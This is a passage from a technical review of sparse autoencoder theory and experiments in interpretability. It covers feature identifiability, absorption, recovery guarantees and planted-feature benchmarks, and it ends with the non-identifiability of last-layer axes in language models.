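In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different elements on a nonzero share of inputs. To rule this out, they require the elements in each combination that actually occurs to be nearly perpendicular, which is easier to check than the same condition on every possible combination. They also require that no two elements always occur together.

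*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a more favourable result for autoencoders that keep only the k largest coefficients. If such an autoencoder has no reconstruction error and its inputs have exactly the assumed sparsity, its dictionary satisfies Hillar and Sommer's condition, although real autoencoders do have reconstruction error.

### Why activations might be sparse sums at all

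These theorems assume that activation vectors are sparse sums of feature directions. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect this and argue that superposed features can in principle be recovered.

Klindt and colleagues start from a theorem about classifiers by Reizinger and colleagues. The theorem assumes that hidden variables, such as the objects in a scene, generate each input through a complicated process that meets certain conditions. If a network reaches the lowest possible classification loss, its last representation is a linear function of the hidden variables. To illustrate this, Klindt and colleagues added a vision model's representations of an elephant and of a pink ball. The sum was close to the model's representation of a picture containing both.

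The next step is to recover the hidden variables from this linear mixture. If the variables are sparse, compressed sensing can recover them when the directions are known, and the uniqueness theorem covers the case where the directions are unknown. Finally, because nobody knows the true features of a real network, Klindt and colleagues propose judging the result by how interpretable it is. They assume that a true feature is easier to interpret than any mixture of features.

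The main gap is between the first two steps. The theorem about classifiers assumes that there are as many dimensions as hidden variables, which excludes superposition, and that the variables are dense and lie on a sphere. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also note that interpretability depends on context. In the list "apple, orange, android", the odd one out is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if the topic is operating systems.

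A sum of feature directions also loses information about which properties belong together. Adding the directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same vector for a blue triangle with a red square as for a red triangle with a blue square. A model that distinguishes the two scenes must represent more than these four features.

### The atomic theory

Experiments with sparse autoencoders give reasons to doubt that a unique set of features exists. Training runs that differ only in their random starting weights produce different dictionaries, and an element in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, question whether these dictionaries contain a unique and complete list of atomic features. Peng and colleagues argue that such a list could exist even though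 the dictionaries vary.

Their theory has one postulate. For every input, h = Az, where at most k of the n features are active and no feature has a negative value. The directions have length 1, and for some fixed γ > 0,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2k nonzero entries. This is a stronger form of Hillar and Sommer's condition: different sparse lists must give activation vectors that are clearly different.

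Peng and colleagues also assume that the inputs are rich. For every set of k features, some inputs must activate only features from that set, and the features' values on those inputs must not all lie in a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. If k is 2, for example, the pairs of values must not all lie on a finite number of lines through the origin.

Now suppose a competing dictionary satisfies a condition of the same kind, has M elements, uses at most k′ of them at once and rebuilds every activation vector exactly. The theorem has three parts:

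- k′ cannot be smaller than k.
- If M = n and k′ = k, the competing dictionary is the original one, possibly in a different order.
- If M is smaller than n, k′ is at least 2k.

If 20 features are active at once, any smaller exact dictionary must use at least twice as many elements, 40, on some input. This factor of two can't be improved in general. For example, if three features lie along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/√2, 1/√2) and only one is active at a time, dropping the third leaves an exact dictionary of two elements, but inputs with the third feature then need both.

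The first part holds because inputs with a given active set fill k dimensions, which a finite number of smaller subspaces can't cover. For the third part, Peng and colleagues link each feature to the elements of the competing dictionary that are needed to build the feature's direction. If k′ is below 2k, any k features together have fewer than 2k linked elements, while any group of up to 2k features has at least as many linked elements as features. They prove that these two facts make it possible to pair every feature with a different element, so the competing dictionary has at least n elements.

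For almost every choice of directions, the cost of a smaller dictionary is higher still. If M is larger than d,

k′ ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(n − M)/n.

With 4,096 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% fewer elements would have to use at least 411 of its elements on some input, no matter how few features were active originally.

Richness is a strong assumption. The earlier example with French questions, which had an exact alternative with fewer active elements, does not satisfy it because the inputs consist of only three nonzero points. On-or-off features cannot be rich when k is 2 or more, and no finite collection of texts can be rich. Richness also requires every combination of k features to occur, including many that no writer would produce.

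*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar theory with a modified inner product and proves that the sparse representations are unique under stronger conditions.

### Dictionaries that are too small

If a model has far more features than any autoencoder has elements, no autoencoder can learn an exact dictionary. Peng and colleagues therefore also ask what the best dictionary looks like when M is smaller than n.

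For example, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could describe the view with one invented word, "sidewalktree", instead of two. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second invented word, "nosidewalk", used together with "sidewalktree". The invented vocabulary is then no smaller than "tree" and "sidewalk", and it takes two words instead of one to describe a lone tree. If trees and sidewalks appear separately often enough, the ordinary words are the better choice.

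The recovery principle makes this precise. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active, number the features from most to least common, and define the tail mass as

T(M) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + pₙ, with m = M.

This is the total frequency of all the features that would be left out if each of the M elements stood for one of the most common features. The principle states that a dictionary recovers feature i if

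pᵢ ≥ C · T(M),

where the constant C doesn't depend on M or n. Recovery means that some element points in nearly the same direction as the feature and is active on nearly the same inputs.

The dictionary must allow k active elements, and its average squared error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible. In the data, exactly k features must be active on each input, their values must spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, and whenever one feature is active, every other feature must have at least some fixed probability of being absent.

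The proof compares the learned dictionary with one that keeps only the M most common features. That dictionary's average error is at most kT(M), so the learned dictionary's error is at most a constant times kT(M). If a feature is much more common than T(M), most inputs that contain it must have small errors. Wherever the errors are small for a whole active set, some k dictionary elements span nearly the same subspace as the k features in that set. Intersecting the subspaces that contain the feature isolates it, as with the three planes.

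The guarantee covers few features. If pᵢ falls as 1/i², the tail mass is proportional to about 1/M, and the guarantee covers roughly the first √(M/C) features. Even with C = 1, it covers only about 100 features for a dictionary of 10,000 elements. If pᵢ falls only as 1/i, roughly as word frequencies do, the tail is so heavy that the guarantee may not cover even the most common feature. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations with 4,096 known features in 512 dimensions, and they think a stronger theorem is possible.

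### Features that never occur alone

The recovery principle excludes features that always occur together. If features i and j are active on exactly the same inputs, the data determine only the plane that their directions span, because other pairs of directions in that plane can produce the same vectors with the same number of active elements. If the two features' values are also always in the same proportion, a single element can replace both.

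A more common case is a general "parent" feature and a specific "child" that is active only when the parent is. A text that mentions a dog also mentions a pet, for instance, but not every pet is a dog. Let i be the parent and j the child. Their contribution to the activation vector is zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ. Adding and subtracting λzⱼaᵢ, for any number λ ≥ 0, gives

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ).

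The right-hand side describes the same vector with a different child direction, aⱼ − λaᵢ. The child's value is still zⱼ, so it is active on the same inputs as before. The parent's value is now zᵢ + λzⱼ. This is positive whenever zᵢ is, and it is zero whenever zᵢ is zero, because the child is then inactive too. Rescaling the new child direction to length 1 doesn't change which inputs either feature is active on.

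The data therefore determine which inputs activate the parent and the child, but not the child's direction. The choice of direction affects interventions because, with λ = 1, the direction for "dog" becomes "dog minus pet", and adding it to an activation vector would strengthen "dog" while weakening "pet".

The same identity with a negative λ leads to a fault called feature absorption. If both values are always 1 when the child is active, λ = −1 reduces the parent's value to zero on those inputs, so the "pet" element is inactive on dogs, and the child's element points along aᵢ + aⱼ. This description uses fewer active elements, so it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows the effect in a toy model with four perpendicular features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they were independent, but merged the directions of two features when one occurred only with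 the other. Peng and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that a child's value can be much larger than its parent's, so that a negative λ would sometimes make the parent's value negative.

Under similar assumptions, they prove a recovery principle for families of one parent and two children. A dictionary recovers all three features if the parent's frequency is at least a constant times the total frequency of the families beyond the M/3 most common. Recovery here concerns only which inputs the features are active on.

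### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They used about 90 million embedded texts and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, for uses such as search, and does not predict the next token, so the results bear only indirectly on autoregressive models. Peng and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on residual streams.

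The first prediction is that common features in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the 4,096-element dictionaries, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries. They also retrained some of the Gemini dictionaries from different random starting weights.

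| Elements in the Gemini dictionary | Directions matched in every larger dictionary | Directions matched in a second dictionary of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 54% |

The number of persistent directions rises from about 300 to almost 16,000, as the theory predicts. But in a dictionary of 32,768 directions, using a different random start is enough to change nearly half of them. In the larger dictionaries, the persistent directions tend to be more common, which fits the idea that the unstable ones are those the recovery principle does not cover.

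The threshold of 0.7 is also lenient, because an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. A "pet plus dog" element would therefore count as a match for "pet". As a check, elements can also be matched by their activity on texts, and by that measure 60% of the Gemini elements and 66% of the Nemotron elements persisted.

The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 elements on five collections, including one drawn from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of dictionary directions matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components, for which the median was 1%. Principal components are a weak baseline, however, because they can rotate freely when several directions have similar variance. A comparison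 with randomised models would test whether the shared features come from the embedding model or from the structure of text.

The third prediction is that large dictionaries contain both parents and children. Peng and colleagues looked for the single element that best matched each category in three hierarchies: the first letters of words, places, and species. At every level of the hierarchies, the matches were best on average in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 elements.

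Some parents disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and later returned. The next table shows how many words with each prefix activated the best Gemini element for "starts with a".

| Elements in the dictionary | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

To explain this pattern, Peng and colleagues describe learned elements as "molecules" made of atomic features. Suppose every pet in the data is a cat or a dog, and "pet", "cat" and "dog" each have their own direction. A dictionary with room for one element uses a mixture of all three directions, which is active on every pet. With two elements, it uses "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no single element covers all pets. With three, it can give "pet", "cat" and "dog" an element each.

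The number of active elements may matter more than the size of the dictionary. The autoencoders with 512 and 2,048 elements could have 32 active at once, while the largest could have 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that parents may vanish mainly because the autoencoder has too few active elements to represent parent and child separately.

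They also suggest that different models may be built from the same atoms. When they compared the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, about 11,000 of the 131,072 elements, or 8%, had a counterpart with an activity correlation of at least 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the number to about 27,000. The matches include elements for mechanical bearings, comments in source code and trade tariffs.

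## Whether sparse autoencoders recover the true features

The uniqueness theorems show that sufficiently sparse data can determine the features, but they assume an exhaustive search. A sparse autoencoder instead minimises a training loss, computes all its coefficients in one step and starts from random weights. It can miss the true features if their directions don't minimise the loss, if one step isn't enough to compute the right coefficients, or if training stops at a poor solution.

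Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks whether a sparse autoencoder finds features that the network uses or imposes new coordinates that merely make the activations easier to describe. Classical results on dictionary learning settle this question when the data are exactly sparse and the features occur in many different combinations. Features in a language model tend to occur together, so Levine lists the general case as an open problem. The problem is to determine when every dictionary that minimises the loss contains the true directions, and when it merges features that occur together.

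### Reconstruction without a sparsity penalty

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study a simplified autoencoder that has no bias terms and uses each dictionary element both to detect a feature and to reconstruct it. Its loss measures only reconstruction error. They assume that the features are independent and equally common, and that the dictionary has at least as many elements as there are features. They conclude that the true feature directions minimise the loss if the features share dimensions by forming opposite pairs or polygons.

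A sparse autoencoder can find the right feature directions and still give the wrong coefficients. In one example, three features in a plane point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with values 0.5, 1 and 0.8. The last two largely cancel, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2) and the autoencoder's coefficients are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues call this reduction feature shrinking. The ranking also changes, since feature 2 has the highest value but feature 1 gets the largest coefficient. In another example, three features 120 degrees apart have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 but coefficients 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the features vanish.

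The reconstruction error doesn't reveal the shrinking. In the first example, the autoencoder rebuilds (0.5, 0.2) perfectly even though two of its three coefficients are too low by 0.8, because those two errors cancel just as the features do. A better autoencoder couldn't recover the true coefficients, because 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activation vector.

Both problems disappear if the features are so rare that almost no input contains more than one. Cui and colleagues prove that the true directions are optimal in this case, provided that no two of them have a positive inner product. If M also equals n, they conclude that no other dictionary is optimal. Language models are far from meeting these conditions. At most 2d directions can have no positive inner products between them, and the dictionaries for Claude had up to 300 elements active on a token.

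With a ReLU, even these results have exceptions, because the loss has no sparsity penalty. A dictionary with four elements in a plane, along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), has zero loss on every input, because each opposed pair returns one coordinate of the activation vector, whatever its sign. The loss stays zero if all four elements are rotated by 45 degrees. So if the true features lie along the original four directions, the rotated dictionary has the same loss as the true one, although each of its elements is 45 degrees from the nearest feature. If the true features are instead three directions 120 degrees apart, the four elements have a lower loss than the true directions whenever two features are active at different strengths.

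Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that this is a general problem. Their theory covers autoencoders with separate encoders and decoders, as well as related methods such as transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. If the average number of active features, np, is at most 1, they can approximate the loss by considering only inputs with a single active feature. The approximate loss is zero if and only if

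Dσ(Eaᵢ) = aᵢ for every feature i,

where E is the encoder matrix, D is the dictionary and σ is the activation function. When M is larger than n, these equations have many solutions, including some in which no element matches any feature. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with four planted features and an autoencoder that has almost zero loss but recovers none of them.

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has recovered the true features, because a dictionary rotated by 45 degrees can reconstruct the same activations equally well. A sparsity penalty can help, because the rotated dictionary needs two coefficients of 0.71 to build a feature that the true dictionary builds with one coefficient of 1. The penalty is 1.41λ for the rotated dictionary and λ for the true one, so the true dictionary has the lower total loss.

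### Feature absorption

The same penalty causes absorption in nested features such as "pet" and "dog". Suppose "pet" lies along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1), and each has the value 1 when active. If the autoencoder's two elements lie along these directions, the penalty is 2λ for texts about dogs, at (1, 1), and λ for texts about other pets, at (1, 0). Replacing the "dog" element with one along (1/√2, 1/√2) lowers the penalty for dogs to 1.41λ and keeps the reconstruction perfect, but leaves the "pet" element inactive on texts about dogs.

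No other pair of elements gives a lower loss. The elements have length 1, so the coefficients that build a vector must add up to at least the vector's length. An element that points in the same direction as the vector reaches this minimum, and the data contain only two directions, so two elements can reach it for every text. The argument also holds if the autoencoder reconstructs the vectors less accurately to reduce the penalty. Absorption therefore minimizes this loss, and better training would not remove it.

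*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) describes a theorem from Levine's research agenda, MAIS (Math for AI Safety). For two nested features, the best dictionary has one element along the parent's direction and one along the joint direction of parent and child. The theorem concerns exact sparse coding, which finds the best coefficients for each input separately instead of using an encoder, so the child's direction merges with the parent's because of the objective and not because of a weak encoder.

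*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) extends the comparison to cases where the general feature's value is always c times the specific one's. If the specific feature has the value z, absorption lowers the penalty by

λz(1 + c − √(1 + c²)).

For c = 1, the saving is 0.59λz. This saving depends on the fixed ratio, because a single element can't match the direction of every text about a dog if the two values vary independently. More broadly, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* finds that dictionary learning tends to preserve features if turning one off leaves the range of the others unchanged. Nested features violate this condition, since a text that isn't about a pet can't be about a dog.

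Tang and colleagues explain why an encoder can produce absorption. If one unit can respond to four breeds of dog, two units can divide the breeds, with one responding only to Border Collies and the other to the remaining three. The sparsity penalty can make this division better than the alternative.

A strong penalty can also have the opposite effect and remove the specific features. *HiPACE* (2026) considers k active child features that share a general direction of length 1, each with its own perpendicular detail of length α. Every active element costs λ. Giving each child an element costs λk in total, while a single element for the general direction costs λ + α²k, because it leaves out all the details. The single element is at least as good when

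α² ≤ λ(1 − 1/k).

With four active children, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the loss is 2 for the child elements and 1.5 for the single element. This calculation compares only two dictionaries, and a third might have a lower loss than both.

### Where training can stop

Even if the true dictionary has the lowest loss, training may not reach it. In the smallest example from Tang and colleagues, two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never occur together. The autoencoder has two units and keeps only the larger coefficient. Unit 1 has the probe (1, 1) and writes along (½, ½), and all of unit 2's weights are zero.

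Either feature gives unit 1 a coefficient of 1, so the autoencoder reconstructs both as (½, ½). The squared error is ½ for each feature, or 1 in total. With one unit per feature, the error would be zero.

Nevertheless, the gradient is zero. The remaining error is (½, −½) for feature 1 and (−½, ½) for feature 2. The two errors cancel in the gradient for unit 1's writing direction. Both are also perpendicular to that direction, so slightly changing either coefficient doesn't reduce the error. Unit 2 is never active, so it receives no gradient. Training that started here would leave unit 1 polysemantic and unit 2 dead.

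Tang and colleagues consider divisions of the features into groups where at least one group has two or more features. They prove that similar points exist for every such division that an encoder can produce with one unit per group. Small changes to the encoder alone, or to the decoder alone, can't lower the loss at these points. Changing both together sometimes can, so the theorem doesn't show that training gets stuck at all of them.

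Resampling, a common remedy, restarts dead units so that they respond to poorly reconstructed inputs. Tang and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1 8B with a dictionary of 131,072 elements and reached a lower final loss. The result fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that the restarted units represent true features.

### An algorithm with a guarantee

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, analyse the training process itself. Their algorithm, bias adaptation, replaces the sparsity penalty with direct control over how often each unit is active. During training, it adjusts the constant that each unit adds to its input, keeping the unit's activity sparse without letting the unit die. They prove that the algorithm recovers all the features under a particular model of the data and of training:

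- Every activation vector is a sum of feature directions.
- No feature has a negative value, and at most k features are active at once.
- n may be larger than d, but it can grow only as fast as some power of d.
- The features are identifiable, in a sense that the paper defines.
- The autoencoder is wide enough for some units to start in favourable positions.

The proof covers a simplified version of the algorithm and assumes that the inputs to the units behave approximately like Gaussian noise. Chen and colleagues believe it is the first proof that an algorithm for training sparse autoencoders recovers the true features. It shows that gradient-based training can succeed despite the poor solutions that Tang and colleagues describe. The proof doesn't apply to the usual algorithms, and nobody can check directly whether a language model's activations meet its conditions.

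Chen and colleagues also developed a practical version that manages units in groups and tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B. This version balanced sparsity against reconstruction error as well as the best existing methods, and it learned more consistent features across training runs than TopK, which keeps only the k largest coefficients on each input. But because the model's true features aren't known, the experiment couldn't measure how well the method recovered them.

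### Experiments with planted features

Researchers can measure recovery if they create the activation vectors themselves. Plascencia followed a protocol from the MAIS agenda, with 256 random feature directions in 64 dimensions. Each ordinary feature was active on one input in 32, with a value between 1 and 2, so about eight were active at once. In some versions of the data, a share of the features were children, each of which occurred only with a particular parent feature. The autoencoder was a standard one with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the coefficients.

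Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders, 20 for each of ten combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size. Full recovery meant that every feature had its own dictionary element with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. No run achieved this, and none merged two features in the way the theorem describes. Across all runs, 0.4% of features had a match.

The reconstructions were nearly perfect, even though the median similarity between a feature and the closest element ranged from 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings. The best of 256 random directions in 64 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.34 with a given feature, so the autoencoders had learned something about the features. But they used far too many elements. In the runs without nested features, about 123 elements were active on an average input that contained eight features. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase.

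Nesting can't be the main cause, because recovery also failed when all the features were independent. Training for twice as many updates at the most favourable penalty raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Doubling the dictionary to 512 elements helped more, raising the median from 0.57 to 0.71 at another setting, but only 3.6% of the features had a match. Plascencia then trained another 3,300 autoencoders with the usual method of small random batches, covering all 165 combinations in the protocol. A third of them had only 128 elements, too few to recover every feature. The others were large enough in principle, but none of them recovered every feature.

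These results don't contradict the MAIS theorem. The theorem describes the best solution for two features with exact coding, whereas Plascencia trained autoencoders with one-step encoders on 256 features. Nobody knows the best solution for the loss used to train those autoencoders, so the experiment doesn't show that training failed to find it.

Korznikov and colleagues tested newer designs on 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of elements and the correct target for how many should be active. In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

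| Design | How it limits activity | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Fixed number of elements per input | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | Fixed average over a batch of inputs | Almost none | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Learned threshold for each element | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Nested dictionaries of several sizes | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK had only three features out of 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. With varied frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance but found mostly the most common features.

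A wrong dictionary can explain much of the variance because it has so many elements to choose from. Twenty fixed random directions in 100 dimensions explain only about 20% of the variance on average, but an autoencoder can choose a different 20 of its 3,200 elements for each input. This also happens with real activations. In one comparison on a language model, an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder explained 85% of the variance, and one whose dictionary stayed at its random starting directions explained 58%.

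Both studies also suggest that reconstruction improves mostly early in training. Plascencia found that the reconstruction error fell sharply within a few thousand updates, after which the elements changed direction only slowly. Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss on language models levels off while many elements are still close to their starting directions. Once an autoencoder can combine poorly aligned elements into good reconstructions, little error remains to push them towards the true features.

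### How crowded the tests were

Some of these tests may have been too crowded for any one-step encoder. Li and colleagues' formula for linear probes with the best shared threshold roughly estimates how many dimensions such an encoder needs, even if it knows the directions. The formula assumes that features are simply on or off, which the planted features here are not. Tang and colleagues provide a less crowded comparison, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and about ten active at once.

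| Test | n | d | k | Dimensions needed for one-step reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plascencia, no nesting | 256 | 64 | 8 | 230 | No full recovery with ReLU |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 840 | TopK succeeded, three others failed |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 768 | 10 | 340 | TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered about 85% |

BatchTopK and Matryoshka failed in the crowded test but did almost as well as TopK in the roomier one. Crowding is a plausible reason, although the dictionary in the roomier test was also much larger than the number of features. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because a ReLU autoencoder with a sparsity penalty and a JumpReLU autoencoder recovered no features at a similarity of 0.95 even in the roomier test. TopK, however, learned nearly all the directions in 100 dimensions, so an autoencoder can learn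 a direction without reading its feature correctly on every input.

Tang and colleagues also tried fixing some elements to known feature directions during training, which they call feature anchoring. For TopK autoencoders, it raised the recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6%. To use this in a language model, researchers would first have to know some features from another source.

Language models may also have too many features for one-step reading to work reliably. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 elements for 2,304 dimensions, and 160 elements were active in one of the main comparisons. If the model had that many features, all equally strong when active, one-step reading would need about 10,000 dimensions. Weakly active features interfere less, so the real requirement may be much lower.

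### The cost of encoding in one step

Exact sparse coding searches for the best coefficients separately for each input. An autoencoder learns one encoder and uses it for every input, which is much faster but less accurate. The amortisation gap measures this inaccuracy as the difference between the average loss with the encoder's coefficients and the average loss with the best possible coefficients for the same dictionary. Mencattini and colleagues, who credit O'Neill and colleagues with the formal treatment, note that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and training is good enough.

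With the three feature directions at 120 degrees, a standard encoder can miss a weak feature. When the features had the values 1, 0.4 and 0, probes along the feature directions missed the one with value 0.4, which left a squared error of 0.12. A search over possible feature values recovers it and leaves no error.

No other choice of probe solves the problem completely. If feature 2 is also active, the value of feature 1 is h₁ + h₂/√3, where h₁ and h₂ are the coordinates of the activation vector. If feature 3 is active instead, the value is h₁ − h₂/√3. A single inner product followed by a ReLU can't compute both formulas. To use the right one, the encoder would first have to determine which other features are active.

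Nelson and colleagues cite older evidence that predicting sparse codes is hard to learn. In 2010, Gregor and LeCun found that doing it well required a specialised network that refines its answer over several steps, even when the dictionary was known and the training data included the correct codes.

Several recent methods therefore return to some form of search. The simplest is matching pursuit, which picks the element that best fits the activation vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what remains. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that recalculates all the chosen coefficients after each step, using compressed dictionaries that had already been trained. It scored how well the language model still predicts text from the reconstructions. At the strongest compression, the search raised this score by 0.073 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 for Llama-3.2-1B. The search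 did not change the dictionaries, so the whole improvement came from better coefficients.

Nelson and colleagues changed the autoencoder to allow negative coefficients, so one element can represent both a direction and its opposite. Their design also pushes elements that are active together toward being nearly perpendicular, and it addresses the limits of the usual encoder. Two versions had lower reconstruction errors and more stable results than standard TopK autoencoders.

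Neither of these results shows that the elements match true features, because better coefficients for a wrong dictionary improve the reconstruction without correcting the directions. Tests with planted features give more direct evidence. Plascencia reports that Costa and colleagues found that an encoder based on matching pursuit captured hierarchical structure in synthetic data that ordinary autoencoders missed. But a better search can't prevent absorption under a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, because the MAIS theorem already assumes a perfect search.

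Search also gives up one of the original reasons for using autoencoders, that they read features much as a transformer layer does. But the model has many layers and could spread several steps of inference across them. How powerful an encoder should be depends on how the model reads its own features, which the autoencoder's loss doesn't measure.

### Different random starts

Training the same autoencoder twice can produce different dictionary elements, as Peng and colleagues found in embedding models. Nelson and colleagues report that earlier studies disagree about how stable dictionaries are, but that the coefficients often change between runs even when the dictionary seems fairly stable. A researcher who describes a text by its active elements could therefore get a different description after retraining.

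Nelson and colleagues treat stability as a minimum requirement. If two dictionaries of the same size differ by more than the order and sign of their elements, they can't both be complete and correct lists of the same features. Each may still contain some true features, and elements that reappear in many runs are better candidates than those that appear once.

Stability doesn't guarantee correctness, however. Every training run on nested features could find the same absorbed "dog" element, because that element gives the lowest loss. Plascencia's autoencoders reached losses that agreed to three decimal places across runs with the same settings, but all of them missed nearly every feature. Chen and colleagues found that autoencoders with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients gave consistent features and TopK autoencoders did not. Yet TopK recovered far more of the planted features than the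 penalised ReLU autoencoder in the benchmark of Tang and colleagues.

### Missing features and the language model

In all the experiments with planted features, the data contained the features that the sparse autoencoders missed. A sparse autoencoder's failure to find a feature in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. Rare features are especially likely to be missed, since the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on features of varied frequency found mostly the common ones.

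Researchers can look for a feature more directly by training a linear probe on labelled examples. If a probe detects "pet" equally well in texts about dogs and texts about cats, the "pet" element's failure to activate on dogs is probably an artifact of the autoencoder. The probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

An autoencoder's failure to recover planted features doesn't show that a language model has a definite set of features to find. The planted features were sparse and linearly represented by design, but a language model's activations may not have that structure. If different random starts produce different dictionaries, training may have found different parts of a true list of features, or no such list may exist. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a judgment of the method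 itself.

Better-matched synthetic data could help separate these explanations. Researchers could plant features with roughly the frequencies, correlations and crowding they expect in the model, then train the same kind of autoencoder on the synthetic data and on the model's activations. If it reliably recovered the planted features but gave unstable results on the model, that would be evidence against the model having a simple list of sparse, linear features. If it failed on both, researchers could infer little about the model from the instability.

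An incomplete or distorted dictionary can still contain directions that the model uses. Removing the Arabic element from the one-layer transformer harmed its predictions of Arabic text, and that result doesn't depend on whether the other elements are correct. But an element that has absorbed another feature can pass the same kind of test. Adding an element that combines the directions of "pet" and "dog" would strengthen both features, so the model might well write more about dogs, and the experimenter could easily conclude that the element stands for "dog" alone. Someone using the separate "pet" element to detect texts about pets would miss every dog, even if the model represents each dog as a pet.

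## What is proved about next-token predictors, and why whole models resist analysis

Most theorems about features concern networks or autoencoders that reconstruct their input. A language model learns to predict the next token instead, and only a few theorems deal with this task directly. Most of those few cover only the last layer, where a single formula connects the activations to the predictions.

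### Equal predictions from different axes

Let h be the final activation vector for a text, called the context vector, and let uₜ be the weight vector of token t. The model gives token t the probability

p(t) = exp(h · uₜ) / Σₛ exp(h · uₛ),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The predictions depend on the vectors only through their inner products. Now take any invertible d × d matrix B, multiply every context vector by B, and multiply every token vector by the inverse transpose B⁻ᵀ. The new inner products are

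(Bh) · (B⁻ᵀuₜ) = hᵀBᵀB⁻ᵀuₜ = h · uₜ,

so every probability stays the same for every text, and so does the loss.

For example, suppose that d is 2, and that the first coordinate of h is 1 for French texts and the second is 1 for questions. Let B turn (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ + h₂, h₂). Its inverse transpose turns a token vector (r, s) into (r, s − r), and the score is still

(h₁ + h₂)r + h₂(s − r) = h₁r + h₂s.

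The first coordinate now responds to both French and questions, so it has changed from monosemantic to polysemantic. The two feature directions, which were perpendicular, are now (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their capacities have fallen from 1 each to 0.5 and 0.8. The prediction loss alone therefore can't favour monosemantic axes in the last layer, or even perpendicular features.

Replacing h with Bh changes the feature directions but not the feature values. Linearly independent directions remain linearly independent, so Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem applies to both models or to neither. If it applies, the activations of either model determine the same features. However, the theorem assumes that feature values are sparse, which the prediction loss does not require.

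Other parts of training can narrow the choice of B. If training also penalised the squared lengths of all context and token vectors, a simple form of weight decay, it would favour a particular balance between the two sets, because stretching one shrinks the other. The penalty would still allow any rotation, because rotations don't change lengths. Many models also rescale each context vector to a fixed length before computing the scores, which rules out most stretching but still allows rotations.

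Training favours particular axes only if it treats the coordinates separately. A penalty on the sum of absolute values does this, because rotating a vector can change that sum. Limiting the number of connections, as Gao and colleagues did, has a similar effect. The widely used optimiser Adam scales each weight's update by that weight's own past gradients, so its path also depends on the axes. Activation functions such as ReLU single out the axes inside an MLP, but the final residual stream has no such function. None of these guarantees one feature per axis.

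### Linear properties that all equivalent models share

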